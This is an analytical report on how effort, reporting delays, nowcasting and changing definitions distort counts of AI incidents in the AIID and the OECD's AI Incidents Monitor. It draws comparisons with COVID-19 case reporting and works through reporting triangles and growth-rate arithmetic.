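The AIID's editors have no official total to work towards. If they run out of time, the missing incidents leave no empty rows.

AI incident counts depend on a small number of people. Mengesha and colleagues counted 123 named contributors, who had made an average of 40 submissions each, and an unknown number of anonymous contributors, who had made another 934 in total. The average is misleading because most submitters had sent in a single document and a handful had sent in hundreds, as Richards and colleagues found when they analyzed the database as it stood in March 2025. The most frequent submitters were current or former editors. If one of them stopped submitting for a while, the monthly intake might well drop.

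Richards and colleagues asked one prolific submitter what ended the search for more articles about an incident. The submitter stopped when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when time ran out. The number of documents per incident, which ranged from 1 to 58, therefore depended partly on when one person stopped searching, so the researchers did not use it as a measure of public interest. They were also wary of a group of seven incidents about ShotSpotter, a system that police use to locate gunfire by sound. A small team of editors had submitted many of those documents, so the cluster might reflect the editors' interests.

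The clearest sign that search effort has affected the count comes from 2022, when the AIID took in fewer reports than before. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, attribute this to "a limitation in data collection rather than a true decline in incidents". They were business students at George Washington University, and the AIID published their analysis on its blog. The evidence is limited because they don't explain what went wrong with the collection, and they counted documents rather than incident IDs.

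If they are right, though, 2022 is a poor baseline for measuring growth, and Booth's figure of 50% a year for TIME starts there. At that rate, the count grows by a factor of 2.25 in two years. If the 2022 count missed a third of the incidents that normal collection would have caught, the corrected growth would be a factor of 1.5 over two years, or about 22% a year. Editors may since have filled some of the gap, which would reduce the distortion.

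The AIID's funding and staff have also changed over the years, but it has published no yearly figures for either. McGregor began the work in late 2018 with help from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, and later moved it to the Responsible AI Collaborative. The word "collaborative" reflected a hope that companies and governments would also collect and share incidents. Eight years on, McGregor writes that this has not happened as he hoped. The AIID's own editors and regular contributors still do much of the collecting.

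McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, says that the database had always operated on a tight budget and that hosting costs jumped in December 2025. In the month before, visitors had downloaded enough data to copy the whole database nearly 80,000 times. He appealed for donations and announced a one-year trial of sponsorship by AI safety and compliance firms, which would get early access to the data and a say in the database's development. Contributions pay for entering and labelling incidents, hosting, software and new projects such as automated pipelines. Even with no change in the amount of harm, a bad year for donations could therefore slow the growth of the count, and a successful automated pipeline could speed it up as abruptly as Google's engineers did for the line list.

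### The Balkan and Kosovo searches

In 2026, Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, described two searches in enough detail to show how they affected the database. In the first, between February and April, he looked for incidents that the AIID had missed because English-language media had not covered them. He ran what he called concentrated searches of news outlets and fact-checking services in the Balkans and elsewhere in south-eastern Europe. Many of the cases he found were old.

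The AIID added 109 incident IDs in those three months. The largest category was scams and consumer fraud using synthetic media, with 22 entries. Atherton names nine from the region (one in Albania, one in Kosovo, four in Croatia and three in Bulgaria). In the Albanian case, a Facebook video used the likenesses of an emergency doctor and a journalist to sell a "miracle" cream. The nine IDs all fall between 1451 and 1463, as would be expected if an editor had searched the region's press in one go. Without them, the category would have had 13 entries. Political misinformation had 16, at least one of them Bulgarian, and would probably have come first.

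The second search began when reports of AI-generated and manipulated media around the campaign for Kosovo's 7 June election led Atherton to look more closely at local coverage. He then worked backwards to see what the record would look like if he collected earlier incidents that Kosovo's media had reported and the rest of the world had ignored. These included two sets of airport videos of supposed diaspora voters, one supporting the politician Albin Kurti and the other opposing him.

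This produced 15 entries, with IDs 1513 to 1524 and 1529 to 1531. They make up a tenth of the 148 entries that the AIID added between May and July, while Kosovo has about 0.02% of the world's population. Fourteen of the 15 are in the political category, which had 25 entries altogether.

A reader who didn't know about the search would see political incidents rise by 56% between the two batches, from 16 to 25. Without the Kosovo entries in the second batch, the count falls from 16 to 11. Incidents involving robots, vehicles and other physical systems grew even faster, from 7 to 18, and Atherton mentions autonomous vehicles as another cluster that editorial work can produce.

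Atherton warned that the concentrations "should not be interpreted as measures of how frequently harms occurred" in a country, at a company or during those three months. They partly reflected what he had researched and processed. He gave the same warning about the thematic categories.

The searches preserved cases that belong in the archive and that someone relying on international news would probably never have found. However, each search made incidents in one place more likely to be recorded, but not incidents elsewhere. Some of the Kosovo entries are dated 2025, so they add to the count for a year that people are already using to measure growth. An editor who wanted to measure a trend reliably would search the same sources in the same way every month and not follow up interesting leads. That conflicts with Atherton's aim, which was to build a fuller record.

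### What an effort log would contain

The comparison between the AIID and the COVID Tracking Project fails here because the project's volunteers mostly copied official figures. Twice as many volunteers would have made fewer errors and perhaps published earlier in the evening, but they would not have found more infections. The same is true of BroadStreet, where *Reliability of COVID-19 data* reports that roughly 120 volunteers entered county totals every day. The case count depended on the effort made in laboratories and health departments. The Atlantic's article describes faxed results that never made it into state totals, and rapid tests in schools and nursing homes that the states lost track of.

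Submitters and editors find the incidents in the AIID, and twice as many people reading local newspapers would almost certainly find more. Their effort directly affects the count, as laboratory testing did in the pandemic, but nobody publishes how much searching they do. The database records who submitted each document and when, but the number of submissions can't substitute for the number of tests, because people submit an article when they already think it describes an incident. Using submissions this way would be like calculating test positivity from a list of people who had reported a positive result. To calculate a comparable rate, the AIID would also need to know about the searches that found nothing.

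An effort log would therefore begin with the searches. For each one, it would list the date, the search terms, the languages and outlets, and the period covered. It would also list how many articles someone read and how many new incidents they found, even if there were none. Many contributors don't search at all and submit what they happen to read. For them, the log could list only the number of active contributors each month.

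It would also need editors' hours and the number of unprocessed submissions in the queue. A steady count with a growing queue would suggest that the editors had reached their capacity, while a rising count with a shrinking queue might mean only that they were catching up. Hours alone would not be enough, because the work done on each case can change. In the CDC's log, the number of new cases per hour of work rose from about 0.5 to 50 in six weeks because staff recorded far less about each case. The log should therefore include changes of method too. Mengesha and colleagues mention that some contributors now use Google Translate and language models to cover foreign news, which must let them cover more in an hour of searching than they used to.

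The easiest addition would be a label on each incident ID showing whether it came from an outside submission, a routine alert or a special search. Analysts could then leave the Kosovo entries out of a trend without removing them from the archive.

They could also use the number of articles read to calculate a yield, similar to test positivity. Suppose editors read 10,000 articles in one quarter and found 100 incidents, then read 20,000 in the next and found 160. The count would rise by 60%, but the yield would fall from 10 incidents per thousand articles to 8. Harm might have become rarer, or the editors might have read the most promising sources first. An analyst could use the log to narrow down the explanations, but would still have to know which articles the editors had added.

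## Delays, backlogs and revised totals

Six of the Kosovo incidents that Atherton added to the AIID in 2026 had happened in 2025, so an analyst would count them in 2025 by event date or in 2026 by entry date. The time between the two dates is the reporting delay.

A total by entry date is final as soon as the period ends, but it mixes recent events with old ones. A total by event date counts events in the period when they happened, but it keeps changing for months or years, mostly through backfill, the later additions to a period that has already ended. The most recent period is usually the one people most want to know about, and it has had the least time for backfill.

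### Weekends, holidays and bulk uploads

The COVID Tracking Project counted cases by the date its volunteers entered them. Each day's figure for new cases was the increase in each state's running total since the previous afternoon. If a state updated its website after the volunteers had finished, the added cases went into the next day's figure.

Many states sorted their own figures by event date, so a state's figures could differ from the project's without either being wrong. Suppose a state enters five test results on a Friday: one from a swab taken on Wednesday, two from Thursday and two from Friday. The state's chart shows two tests for Friday, and the project's shows five.

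State charts also changed after publication. On 9 September 2020, Florida's chart showed 2,352 cases for 8 September. A day later, it showed 2,337 for 8 September, so revisions could lower a count as well as raise it. Rhode Island kept revising its past figures as laboratories sent in more results, and the project's series gradually diverged from the state's.

Testing and reporting slowed at weekends. Staff caught up on Mondays and Tuesdays, which produced spikes later in the week. Holidays caused a larger apparent fall, then a larger apparent rise. The project therefore advised people to use 7- or 14-day averages. Every seven-day window contains exactly one weekend, so the weekly pattern cancels out.

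Averages work less well for a bulk upload, when a laboratory or county sends in many old results at once. Suppose a state reports 1,000 cases a day and one Wednesday also uploads 7,000 old ones. The daily figure jumps to 8,000. The seven-day average doubles to 2,000, stays there for a week and then drops back, which looks like a short outbreak.

A backlog also hides cases while it builds up. Public Health England left 15,841 positive results out of its daily totals between 25 September and 2 October 2020 because some data files had exceeded their maximum size. It added them to the totals for the following weekend. Daily totals by entry date were therefore too low for eight days and then far too high for two. Counting by event date allows the missing cases to be assigned to the correct days later, but a chart viewed on 1 October would still have omitted them.

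### The reporting triangle

Epidemiologists deal with late entries by arranging counts in a reporting triangle. Each row is a period in which events happened, and each column is a delay. For example, a health department might enter half of each week's cases in the same week, 30% a week later and the last 20% a week after that.

| Week of infection | Entered the same week | One week later | Two weeks later | Total so far |
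|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Week 2 | 60 | 36 | not yet known | 96 |
| Week 3 | 72 | not yet known | not yet known | 72 |

The totals in the last column fall from 100 to 72 only because the later weeks are incomplete. The first column shows the cases for all three weeks after the same reporting delay, and these rise by 20% a week.

Nowcasting means estimating the final count of a recent period from its incomplete count and past delays. The simplest version is a single division:

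estimated final count = count so far ÷ share that earlier periods had reached at the same age

Week 1 had reached 80% of its final count one week after it ended, so the estimate for week 2 is 96 ÷ 0.8 = 120. Week 1 had reached 50% of its final count by the time it ended, so the estimate for week 3 is 72 ÷ 0.5 = 144. Real nowcasting models also estimate the uncertainty in these figures and smooth out irregular delays, but they rely on the same idea.

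The division gives the right answer only if the delays stay the same. Suppose the department hired more staff at the start of week 3 and now enters 60% of cases in the same week. The 72 cases are then 60% of 120, and the outbreak has stopped growing. If several staff were off sick instead and the share fell to 40%, the 72 cases are 40% of 180, and the outbreak is growing much faster than the nowcast suggests. An analyst who doesn't know about the staffing can't tell whether the total is 120, 144 or 180 until the later entries arrive.

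A search for old cases causes a different error. Suppose that in week 3 somebody finds 25 forgotten forms from week 1. The total for week 1 rises to 125, and the share entered in the same week drops from 50% to 40%. Because the analyst treats this one-off search as a normal delay, the estimate for week 3 rises from 144 to 180, although nothing about week 3 has changed.

Even a perfect nowcast estimates only the final reported count. It adds cases that will be reported later, but not infections that will never be recorded.

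### How old the AIID's new entries are

The AIID dates nearly every incident, and its quarterly roundups list new incident IDs with those dates. The three roundups covering November 2025 to July 2026 contain 365 IDs. The table below groups them by whether the listed date falls in the quarter in which the AIID added the incident, in the twelve months before that quarter, or earlier.

| Quarter of entry | New IDs | Same quarter | Preceding 12 months | Earlier | No date |
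|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 108 | 62 | 34 | 11 | 1 |
| Feb–Apr 2026 | 109 | 45 | 49 | 15 | 0 |
| May–Jul 2026 | 148 | 56 | 69 | 19 | 4 |
| All three | 365 | 163 | 152 | 45 | 5 |

Only 45% of the new entries describe incidents from the quarter in which they were added. That share fell from 57% in the first batch to 38% in the last. Between those two batches, the number of new entries grew by 37%, but the number of same-quarter incidents fell from 62 to 56. Older incidents nearly doubled, from 45 to 88, and account for almost all of the growth.

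The searches described earlier explain part of this. Of the 15 oldest entries in the batch for February to April, eight are Croatian or Bulgarian cases, such as a video from December 2023 in which the footballer Luka Modrić appeared to endorse an investment platform. Atherton notes that the delay between an event and its ID "can vary considerably", and in his lists it ranges from a few days to more than eight years. The oldest case, about a British betting company's profiling of a problem gambler, is dated July 2017.

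Some of the dates are doubtful. Atherton lists deepfake images of an Irish candidate in the 2024 general election under 16 February 2025, more than two months after the vote, which moves the incident from 2024 into 2025. A catfishing campaign against a Welsh teenager lasted four years but is listed under one date, 13 July 2026. Two unrelated entries, one about a cryptocurrency scam and the other about cameras in lorries, are both dated 1 January 2020, which looks like a placeholder.

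An incident often has no single correct date. In the Taiwanese romance scam on the AI Incident Database's home page, the gang began creating dating profiles in 2022, and prosecutors indicted 57 people on 2 September 2026. An editor could reasonably record either year. If editors tend to choose the date of the news story or court case, delays look shorter and incidents shift into later years, which makes growth look faster. The tally above would then understate how old the new entries are.

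### What the delays do to the latest figures

The same entries form a reporting triangle. It includes only incidents that happened from November 2025 onwards, because the three lists cover those from the start.

| Quarter of event | Entered the same quarter | Next quarter | Two quarters later | Total by the end of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 62 | 28 | 17 | 107 |
| Feb–Apr 2026 | 45 | 28 | not yet known | 73 |
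| May–Jul 2026 | 56 | not yet known | not yet known | 56 |

When counted at the same age, the three quarters had 62, 45 and 56 incidents, a dip followed by a partial recovery. A chart of the totals in the last column would make it look as if AI incidents had almost halved in six months, while a chart of new IDs per quarter would show a rise from 108 to 148. Both charts would use the same database and correct arithmetic.

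The yearly count has the same problem. The three lists contain 166 incidents from the first seven months of 2026. At that pace, the full-year total would be about 285, which is 21% below the 362 that the AI Index gives for 2025. Later entries would probably erase this decline, so an August count is poor evidence that AI harm is falling.

A simple nowcast removes most of the apparent fall. When the November to January quarter ended, its count was 58% of its July total, and a quarter later it was 84%. Dividing the later quarters' counts by these shares gives 73 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 87 for February to April and 56 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 97 for May to July. The series becomes 107, 87 and 97, which shows no clear trend. These figures estimate each quarter's count two quarters after it ends. They are not final totals, because the AIID still adds incidents that are several years old.

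The estimate of 97 is also uncertain. Its 58% comes from a single earlier quarter, and chance alone would leave a range of roughly 65 to 130. The count for February to April grew by 62% in the following three months, compared with 45% for November to January. The forecast for the May to July count after one more quarter differs by about ten incidents depending on which of these two growth rates is used.

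The Kosovo search also inflated the nowcast for May to July, both by adding to the current count and by making past delays look longer. It accounted for five of the 17 late entries for November to January and eight of the 56 entries for May to July. Without these entries, the earlier quarter has 102 incidents, 61% of which were entered in the same quarter, and the later quarter has 48. The nowcast for May to July then falls from 97 to 79.

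Atherton notes that his list omits several developments involving AI agents from late July because the editors processed them after its last entry. If the list had closed a week later, it would have had a higher count for May to July and perhaps a different leading theme.

Since then the numbering has gone up faster. Atherton's roundup for August to October 2025 covered 101 IDs, and the next three covered 108, 109 and 148. He published the roundup for August to October 2026 on 6 November. By the middle of that month the AI Incident Database had reached Incident 1828, which is 210 past the end of the July list. This is a clear acceleration by entry date, but the previous rise, from 109 to 148, came largely from older incidents. Someone would have to sort the IDs by event date to tell whether 2026 had more incidents than 2025.

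The OECD's AIM has the reverse problem, because its four-day window can turn late coverage of an old event into a new entry with a recent date.

### One year in successive AI Index editions

The AI Index uses the AIID's figures every spring, only a few months after the previous year has ended. Its 2024 edition gave 123 incidents for 2023. The 2025 edition gave 233 for 2024 and described this as a rise of 56.4%, which implies 149 for 2023 (233 ÷ 1.564 ≈ 149). The count for 2023 had therefore grown by 26 incidents, or 21%, between the two editions.

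Stanford therefore got the 56.4% rise by comparing a new count with one that had had an extra year of backfill. If it had compared counts of the same age, using 123 for 2023, the rise would have been 89%.

The 2026 edition calculated its 55% rise from the same 2024 figure of 233, but the AIID had kept adding incidents from that year. Atherton's three lists contain 21 of those incidents, seven of which were added by the end of January 2026. Unless editors removed or redated a similar number, the database's total for 2024 was already above 233 when the 2026 edition appeared. Stanford most likely reused the old figure.

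That may have been an accident, but it made the comparison fairer, because both totals were about the same age. The headline figures of 56% and 55% suggest that recorded incidents grew at a steady pace for two years. Comparing first-published totals throughout gives 89% and then 55%, so growth slowed considerably. This assumes that Stanford took its data at about the same time each year and that the AIID's delays didn't change much. The second assumption is doubtful because the editors' searches vary.

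The 2025 total has also grown. The AIID added 33 incidents from 2025 between February and April 2026, and another 41 between May and July. The last 41 almost certainly came too late for the AI Index. If Stanford took its data at the end of January, the AI Index includes none of these 74 incidents, and the 2025 total was about 436 by the end of July.

| Total for 2024 | Total for 2025 | Rise |
|---|---|---|
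| 233, as first published | 362, as first published | 55% |
| 254, with the 21 later additions | 362, as first published | 43% |
| 254, with the 21 later additions | 436, with the 74 later additions | 72% |

The 254 is a minimum, because the AIID must also have added some 2024 incidents between the first publication of the 233 and November 2025. The true percentages in the last two rows are therefore probably lower than 43% and 72%.

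Delays make the newest year's count too low, so they cannot explain the rise in recorded incidents from 2024 to 2025. They do make the size of the rise uncertain, and this uncertainty is large compared with the differences between years that people discuss. If the AI Index again found 362 incidents, this time for 2026, and compared them with an updated 436 for 2025, it would report a fall of 17% even if the AIID had recorded both years at the same pace.

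The simplest remedy is to print the date the data was taken and to compare each year's count with the previous year's count at the same point after the year ended. Stanford could also publish the updated total for every past year next to the original one, so that readers can see how much a first count usually grows.

### Proposals to nowcast AI incidents

Researchers have begun to apply nowcasting to the AIID. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a case study of 75 autonomous vehicle incidents and another of 296 deepfake incidents. McGregor co-wrote the paper.

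They calculated the delay between each incident and its report, and excluded records with negative delays or delays of more than five years, typically 8% to 13% of the total. They then fitted a log-normal curve to the delays, which suits values that are mostly small but occasionally very large, and scaled up the counts for the most recent months to account for the share of reports they expected to be missing. This is the same division used with the reporting triangle, except that the shares come from a smooth curve instead of the observed data.

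The average delay for autonomous vehicles was 170 days, but the delays were uneven. A curve with the researchers' parameters has a median of only about 17 days, with 59% of reports arriving within 30 days and 82% within 180. To account for late reports, a count of month-old events would need to be divided by 0.59, which raises it by 70%.

Abraham and colleagues corrected only the latest six months of the vehicle series because 95% of the observed delays were shorter than six months. But under their fitted curve, 18% of reports take longer than that, so the curve doesn't fit the data well at long delays. The months just before those six may also have needed correcting.

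For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day, and the researchers corrected the counts for the latest four months. A one-day delay is hard to reconcile with the AIID's own lists. In the batch for May to July 2026, the largest category was scams and impersonation, mostly involving deepfakes or cloned voices, and 15 of the category's 27 incidents had happened before May. The two figures cover different years and probably also measure different things. A newspaper may report on a fake video the day after it appears, while the AIID's editors may not find the article until a year later.

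If the "report date" in the study is the date of the article, the correction accounts only for the delay between an incident and its news coverage. It would not account for delays in collecting reports, including the editors' backlog and their searches of older news, which produced most of the backfill in 2026. To judge how complete the AIID's latest count is, an analyst needs the date on which each incident entered the database.

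Abraham and colleagues propose, among other improvements, delay models that vary over time, to handle "editorial changes or regulatory effects on reporting lag". Such a model could adjust if entries began arriving faster in a certain month. It would still work poorly for entries from a brief search of one country's news, like the one for Kosovo, unless editors labelled them.

Correcting for delay may also matter less than other problems. The researchers compared the AIID's monthly count of vehicle incidents with the collisions that companies must report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The correlation was 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months in either direction raised it to 0.20 at most, which chance could explain, so late reporting was not the main reason the two series disagreed.

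McGregor presented the idea at a workshop on managing AI incidents held by NIST, the US government's standards agency, on 14 May 2026. In his slides, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), he looked back on the AIID's first 6,173 reports and proposed a next step: "Let's Build Some Nowcasting Measures". After presenting the work on vehicles and deepfakes, he concluded that nowcasting was possible "but also super hard".

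He used the word in a broader sense than epidemiologists usually do. His proposal includes completing recent counts, but its larger aim is to judge the current state of a particular kind of incident, for example whether it is still rare, spreading quickly or already routine. In the study, experts on the technology make that judgement using evidence from statistical models. McGregor was more optimistic about a simpler procedure, in which analysts decide only whether use of a technology and harm per unit of use are each rising or falling. He said this could be done "at great scale".

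The direction of a trend is easier to get right than a count, but delays can reverse the direction too, as in the totals of 107, 73 and 56. Anyone can try the narrower kind of nowcast with existing data. The AIID's complete database is available for download and includes the submission date of each document and the date of each incident. Those dates are enough to build a reporting triangle for every quarter since the database opened, and to check how far nowcasts made at the time would have been from the later counts.

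## Changing definitions and counting rules

Totals change when entries arrive late, but also when health officials or database editors change the case definition, the rule for what counts as one case or one incident, as they sometimes do. The count jumps if a new definition takes effect everywhere on one day, but it shifts gradually if offices adopt the definition at different times, and a gradual shift is easy to mistake for a real trend.

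### Hubei adds 13,332 cases in a day

Hubei, the Chinese province at the centre of the first COVID-19 outbreak, reported 14,840 new cases on 13 February 2020, up from 1,638 the day before, according to WITF's *A change in how one Chinese province reports coronavirus* (2020). Until then, the province had counted only patients with a positive laboratory test. It then began to include "clinically diagnosed" patients, suspected cases whose CT scans showed signs of pneumonia. These accounted for 13,332 of the new cases, according to Xinhua's *China's Hubei reports jump in new cases of COVID-19* (2020). That leaves 1,508 laboratory-confirmed cases, 8% fewer than the day before.

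The province made the change so that clinically diagnosed patients would get standard treatment sooner. The University of Hong Kong's School of Public Health pointed out that some of the added diagnoses dated from the preceding days or weeks, so the jump reflected both a wider definition and a backlog. About a week later, China's National Health Commission dropped the clinically diagnosed category, and the daily count fell abruptly a day after the new guidelines (Fortune, 2020).

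Hubei's jump was the most visible of several breaks. The commission issued seven versions of its definition between 15 January and 3 March. Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, estimated how much each one affected case counts. The first version required a link to Wuhan or one of its wet markets, four clinical signs of viral pneumonia (including the failure of antibiotics) and a full genetic sequence of the virus. The second dropped the antibiotic condition and accepted an ordinary PCR test. The fourth accepted links to other affected areas and required fewer clinical signs. The fifth introduced clinical diagnoses in Hubei.

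The researchers assumed that infections grew exponentially until the lockdown of 23 January and changed at a different steady rate afterwards. They also assumed that each new definition multiplied the share of infections that doctors recorded. If cases rose faster around a change in definition than steady growth would allow, the researchers attributed the excess to the new definition. They estimated that the share rose 7.1-fold from version 1 to version 2, 2.8-fold from version 2 to version 4 and 4.2-fold from version 4 to version 5, for a total increase of about 83-fold in less than three weeks.

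Tsang and colleagues estimate that China would have confirmed 232,000 cases by 20 February (range 161,000 to 359,000) if it had used version 5 from the start and had enough tests. The actual count was 55,508, which includes only laboratory-confirmed cases.

The changes also made the virus appear to spread much faster than it did. In Wuhan before the lockdown, recorded cases doubled every 4.5 days, but the adjusted doubling time was 8.7 days. The adjustment lowered the estimated number of people each patient infected at the start of the outbreak from between 2.8 and 3.5 to between 1.8 and 2.0.

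These estimates depend heavily on the assumption of steady growth. If laboratories expanded testing at about the same time as a definition changed, the estimated effect of the definition would include cases that the extra tests had found. *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media*, by contrast, corrected only for the fifth version of the definition, because the release dates of the others did not coincide with abrupt changes in the daily count. But cases were reported an average of 8.6 days after symptoms began, and their number was growing quickly anyway. A wider definition could therefore have raised the count over a week or two without producing a visible jump.

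### Probable cases in the United States

In April 2020 the national council of state epidemiologists and the CDC advised American states to count probable cases as well as confirmed ones. A probable case was someone who met at least two of three criteria: symptoms, contact with an infected person, and a positive antibody test. A Washington Post review, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *CDC wants states to count ‘probable’ coronavirus cases and deaths* (2020), found that at least 24 states, including California, Florida and New York, were not following the advice in early June. New York's governor objected that many probable cases had turned out not to be COVID-19, and North Carolina considered the definition too broad.

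States that adopted the rule later often added all their past probable cases at once. Michigan added more than 5,000 on 5 June 2020. Texas added about 44,000 in December, according to Honolulu Civil Beat's *Hawaii's Coronavirus Count Rises As State Adds Probable Cases To Its Total* (2021). Hawaii added 1,600 in May 2021, on a day when it had 73 new cases, so the change added about as many cases as three weeks of ordinary reporting.

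The national total, added up from state counts, shifted gradually over more than a year from confirmed cases alone toward confirmed plus probable cases. The definition of a probable case also changed. From August 2020, a positive rapid antigen test was enough, even without symptoms or a known contact, according to KFF Health News. The COVID Tracking Project's case column contained confirmed plus probable cases for some states and only confirmed cases for others, according to its *Data Definitions* page. When the project ended, at least five of the 56 jurisdictions still published only confirmed cases, The Atlantic reported.

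The CDC created another break in May 2020 by combining viral tests, which detect current infections, with antibody tests, which look for signs of past ones. According to The Atlantic's *‘How Could the CDC Make That Mistake?’* (2020), the CDC's website listed 10.2 million viral tests one Monday, 15% of them positive. Later that week, it listed 10.8 million tests of any type. The update added 630,205 tests, only 8% of them positive, and overall positivity dropped by about a percentage point.

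Antibody tests usually have lower positivity than viral tests, because many people who take them have never felt ill. Including them made the country appear to be doing more testing, with a smaller share of positive results. Some of the improvement may have been real, but no one could separate it from the effect of the antibody tests using only the published totals. The CDC had also removed from its website a sentence stating that the figures covered only viral tests, and the new wording did not clearly explain the change.

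### A near miss under two AI definitions

The AIID and the OECD disagree about events in which an AI system nearly caused harm. The AIID counts an event as an incident if an AI system allegedly played a part in harming people, property or the environment, or in nearly doing so. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Kevin Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, gives Incident 8, in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights, as an example of near harm.

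Under the OECD's definition, an AI incident must lead directly or indirectly to harm, such as an injury, damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of human rights. The AIID also counts near misses. If a self-driving car runs a red light without hitting anything, the AIID counts the event as an incident, although the OECD classes it as a hazard because it could have caused harm but didn't. If near misses increased and harmful events did not, the AIID's incident count could rise while the OECD's stayed level.

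The AIID has a separate category, called an issue, for harm that has yet to occur or be detected. Paeth and colleagues plan to align this category with the OECD's hazards. If the editors also moved near misses into it, the AIID's incident count would fall immediately, even though the recorded events had not changed.

AIAAIC's rules differ again. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, mention an AIAAIC entry about scientific journals that published papers with AI-generated introductions and conclude that it does not meet the OECD's definition of an incident. AIAAIC could still include it as a controversy.

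### How the AIM turns news into entries

Written definitions determine only part of what the AIM counts. Software has to apply them to the news, which it does in five steps:

1. The system retrieves Event Registry's clusters of articles that carry an AI-related tag such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition". Each cluster counts as one event.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads the summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to AI harm. A larger model, GPT-4o, classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.
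3. The models then classify the individual articles from their full text. The event takes the most common label. If two of three articles describe a hazard, an event that started as an incident becomes a hazard.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the country, type of harm and severity. It works from three articles, chosen from different outlets according to each outlet's ranking in its own country.
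5. The system compares the new summary with those already in the AIM and picks out the ten most similar. The model decides whether any of them belongs with the new event. If none does, the system creates a new entry.

About 1,000 events a day go into this process. The OECD's description puts the daily output at "around 10" incidents or hazards in one place and an average of 30 in another. The AIM's total grew by about 4,400 between Mengesha and colleagues' count in spring 2026 and mid-November. That is 20 to 25 a day, if relabelling old entries contributed little to the growth.

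In November 2024, the OECD switched from older machine-learning techniques to language models for sorting news in the AIM. The new models probably distinguish harm from ordinary AI news differently, so a chart that spans the switch compares counts made by two different methods. The switch could explain some of the "sharp increase" that Stanford found in the AIM's figures.

Suppose the news contains the same events every month, from which the old method yields 200 incidents and the new one 300. With ten months at 200 and two at 300, the 2024 total is 2,600. The 2025 total is 3,600, a 38% rise with no increase in harm. The new method could also have been stricter, and the chart would then understate growth.

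The OECD is relabelling its older entries with the new models to make the series consistent. It says this covers "historical incidents and hazards", which seems to mean events the old method had already accepted. Relabelling those can remove mistakes but can't recover events the old method rejected. Suppose the new models would keep 160 of the 200 old monthly entries and would have found 140 others in the rejected news. If the OECD relabels only the 200, the total for 2024 drops from 2,600 to 2,200 and the false rise grows from 38% to 64%. To remove the break completely, the OECD would have to run the new models on all AI-related news from those years.

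Replacing GPT-4o with another model could cause a further break, even if nobody changed a word of the definition.

The AIM's four-day window for adding articles can also split one incident into several entries. Suppose a teenager dies after months of conversation with a chatbot, and newspapers report the death in March, a lawsuit in October and a settlement the following January. The October and January articles come too late to be added to the March event. The comparison in step 5 may still connect them, but the OECD acknowledges that late articles are likely to become separate events. One death could then produce three entries across two calendar years.

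Splitting distorts growth rates if it inflates some years' counts more than others, and it seems to do so. Mengesha and colleagues searched for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm and found eight matching AIM entries per actual case for 2024 and about 26 for 2025. These ratios are very uncertain because there were so few cases, but lawsuits and general articles about the problem had clearly become more common.

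### What one entry stands for

The AIID has fewer duplicates, but its unit of counting is inconsistent because one incident ID can describe harm to one person or to thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for the same kind of self-harm case and used a language model to estimate how many harmful events each matching entry described. Their results can be used to measure growth in at least five different ways.

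| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| AIID entries about individual people | 2 | 6 | × 3 |
| Harmful events described in the AIID entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | × 5,000 to × 55,000 |
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| AIM cases without duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 | × 3 |

Of the 12 AIID entries for 2025, six concern individual people and three describe safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers. The other three combine many events. One is based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and another on a study of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm. These two entries account for nearly all of the estimated 10,014 to 110,025 events. If OpenAI had not published its figures and nobody had surveyed the personas, the estimate would have been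 a tiny fraction of that, though the same number of people would have been harmed.

Counting people instead of entries therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the result can depend on whether a company releases a statistic. Counting entries is more stable, but it gives a single death the same weight as a harm that affects 100,000 users. American states had a milder version of this problem when some counted tests and others counted people tested. Someone who knew the average number of tests per person could convert one figure to the other, but the number of people per AIID entry varies too much for an average to be useful.

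Paeth and colleagues searched more than 750 AIID incidents for cases that strained the editing rules and found several recurring difficulties. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of tax fraud, and the harm had no clear beginning or end. The AIID has one ID for the whole scandal, although an editor could have treated each family as a separate incident. Some Tesla crashes have their own IDs, while another ID covers a regulator's investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Russian disinformation campaigns have their own IDs, as does one deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president.

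Journalists influence these decisions. If a newspaper describes ten deepfakes as one campaign and gives no details about each, the database editors can hardly create ten records. Other incidents have no identifiable victim. One AIID entry alleges that YouTube disproportionately recommended videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. The harm, if there was any, was to society as a whole. In many cases, editors also can't establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI system.

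The paper doesn't estimate how many of the incidents are ambiguous. Its examples were selected for difficulty rather than at random, so its findings can't show whether different reasonable rules would change the AIID's total by 5% or 50%.

The editors spent years revising their guidelines as new technologies and new kinds of harm appeared. In 2022 three of them proposed a category called a variant, for an event with the same causes, similar harm and the same AI system as a known incident. If a chatbot gives a thousand users the same dangerous advice, the count rises by one if an editor files the later cases as variants of the first, and by a thousand if the editor gives each case its own ID.

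### A different database behind the chart

Switching databases can also make a long-run chart's counts inconsistent from year to year. The AI Index appears to have used AIAAIC for its incident counts in early editions and later switched to the AIID. The Our World in Data chart now shows AIID figures, but its title still uses AIAAIC's phrase "incidents and controversies".

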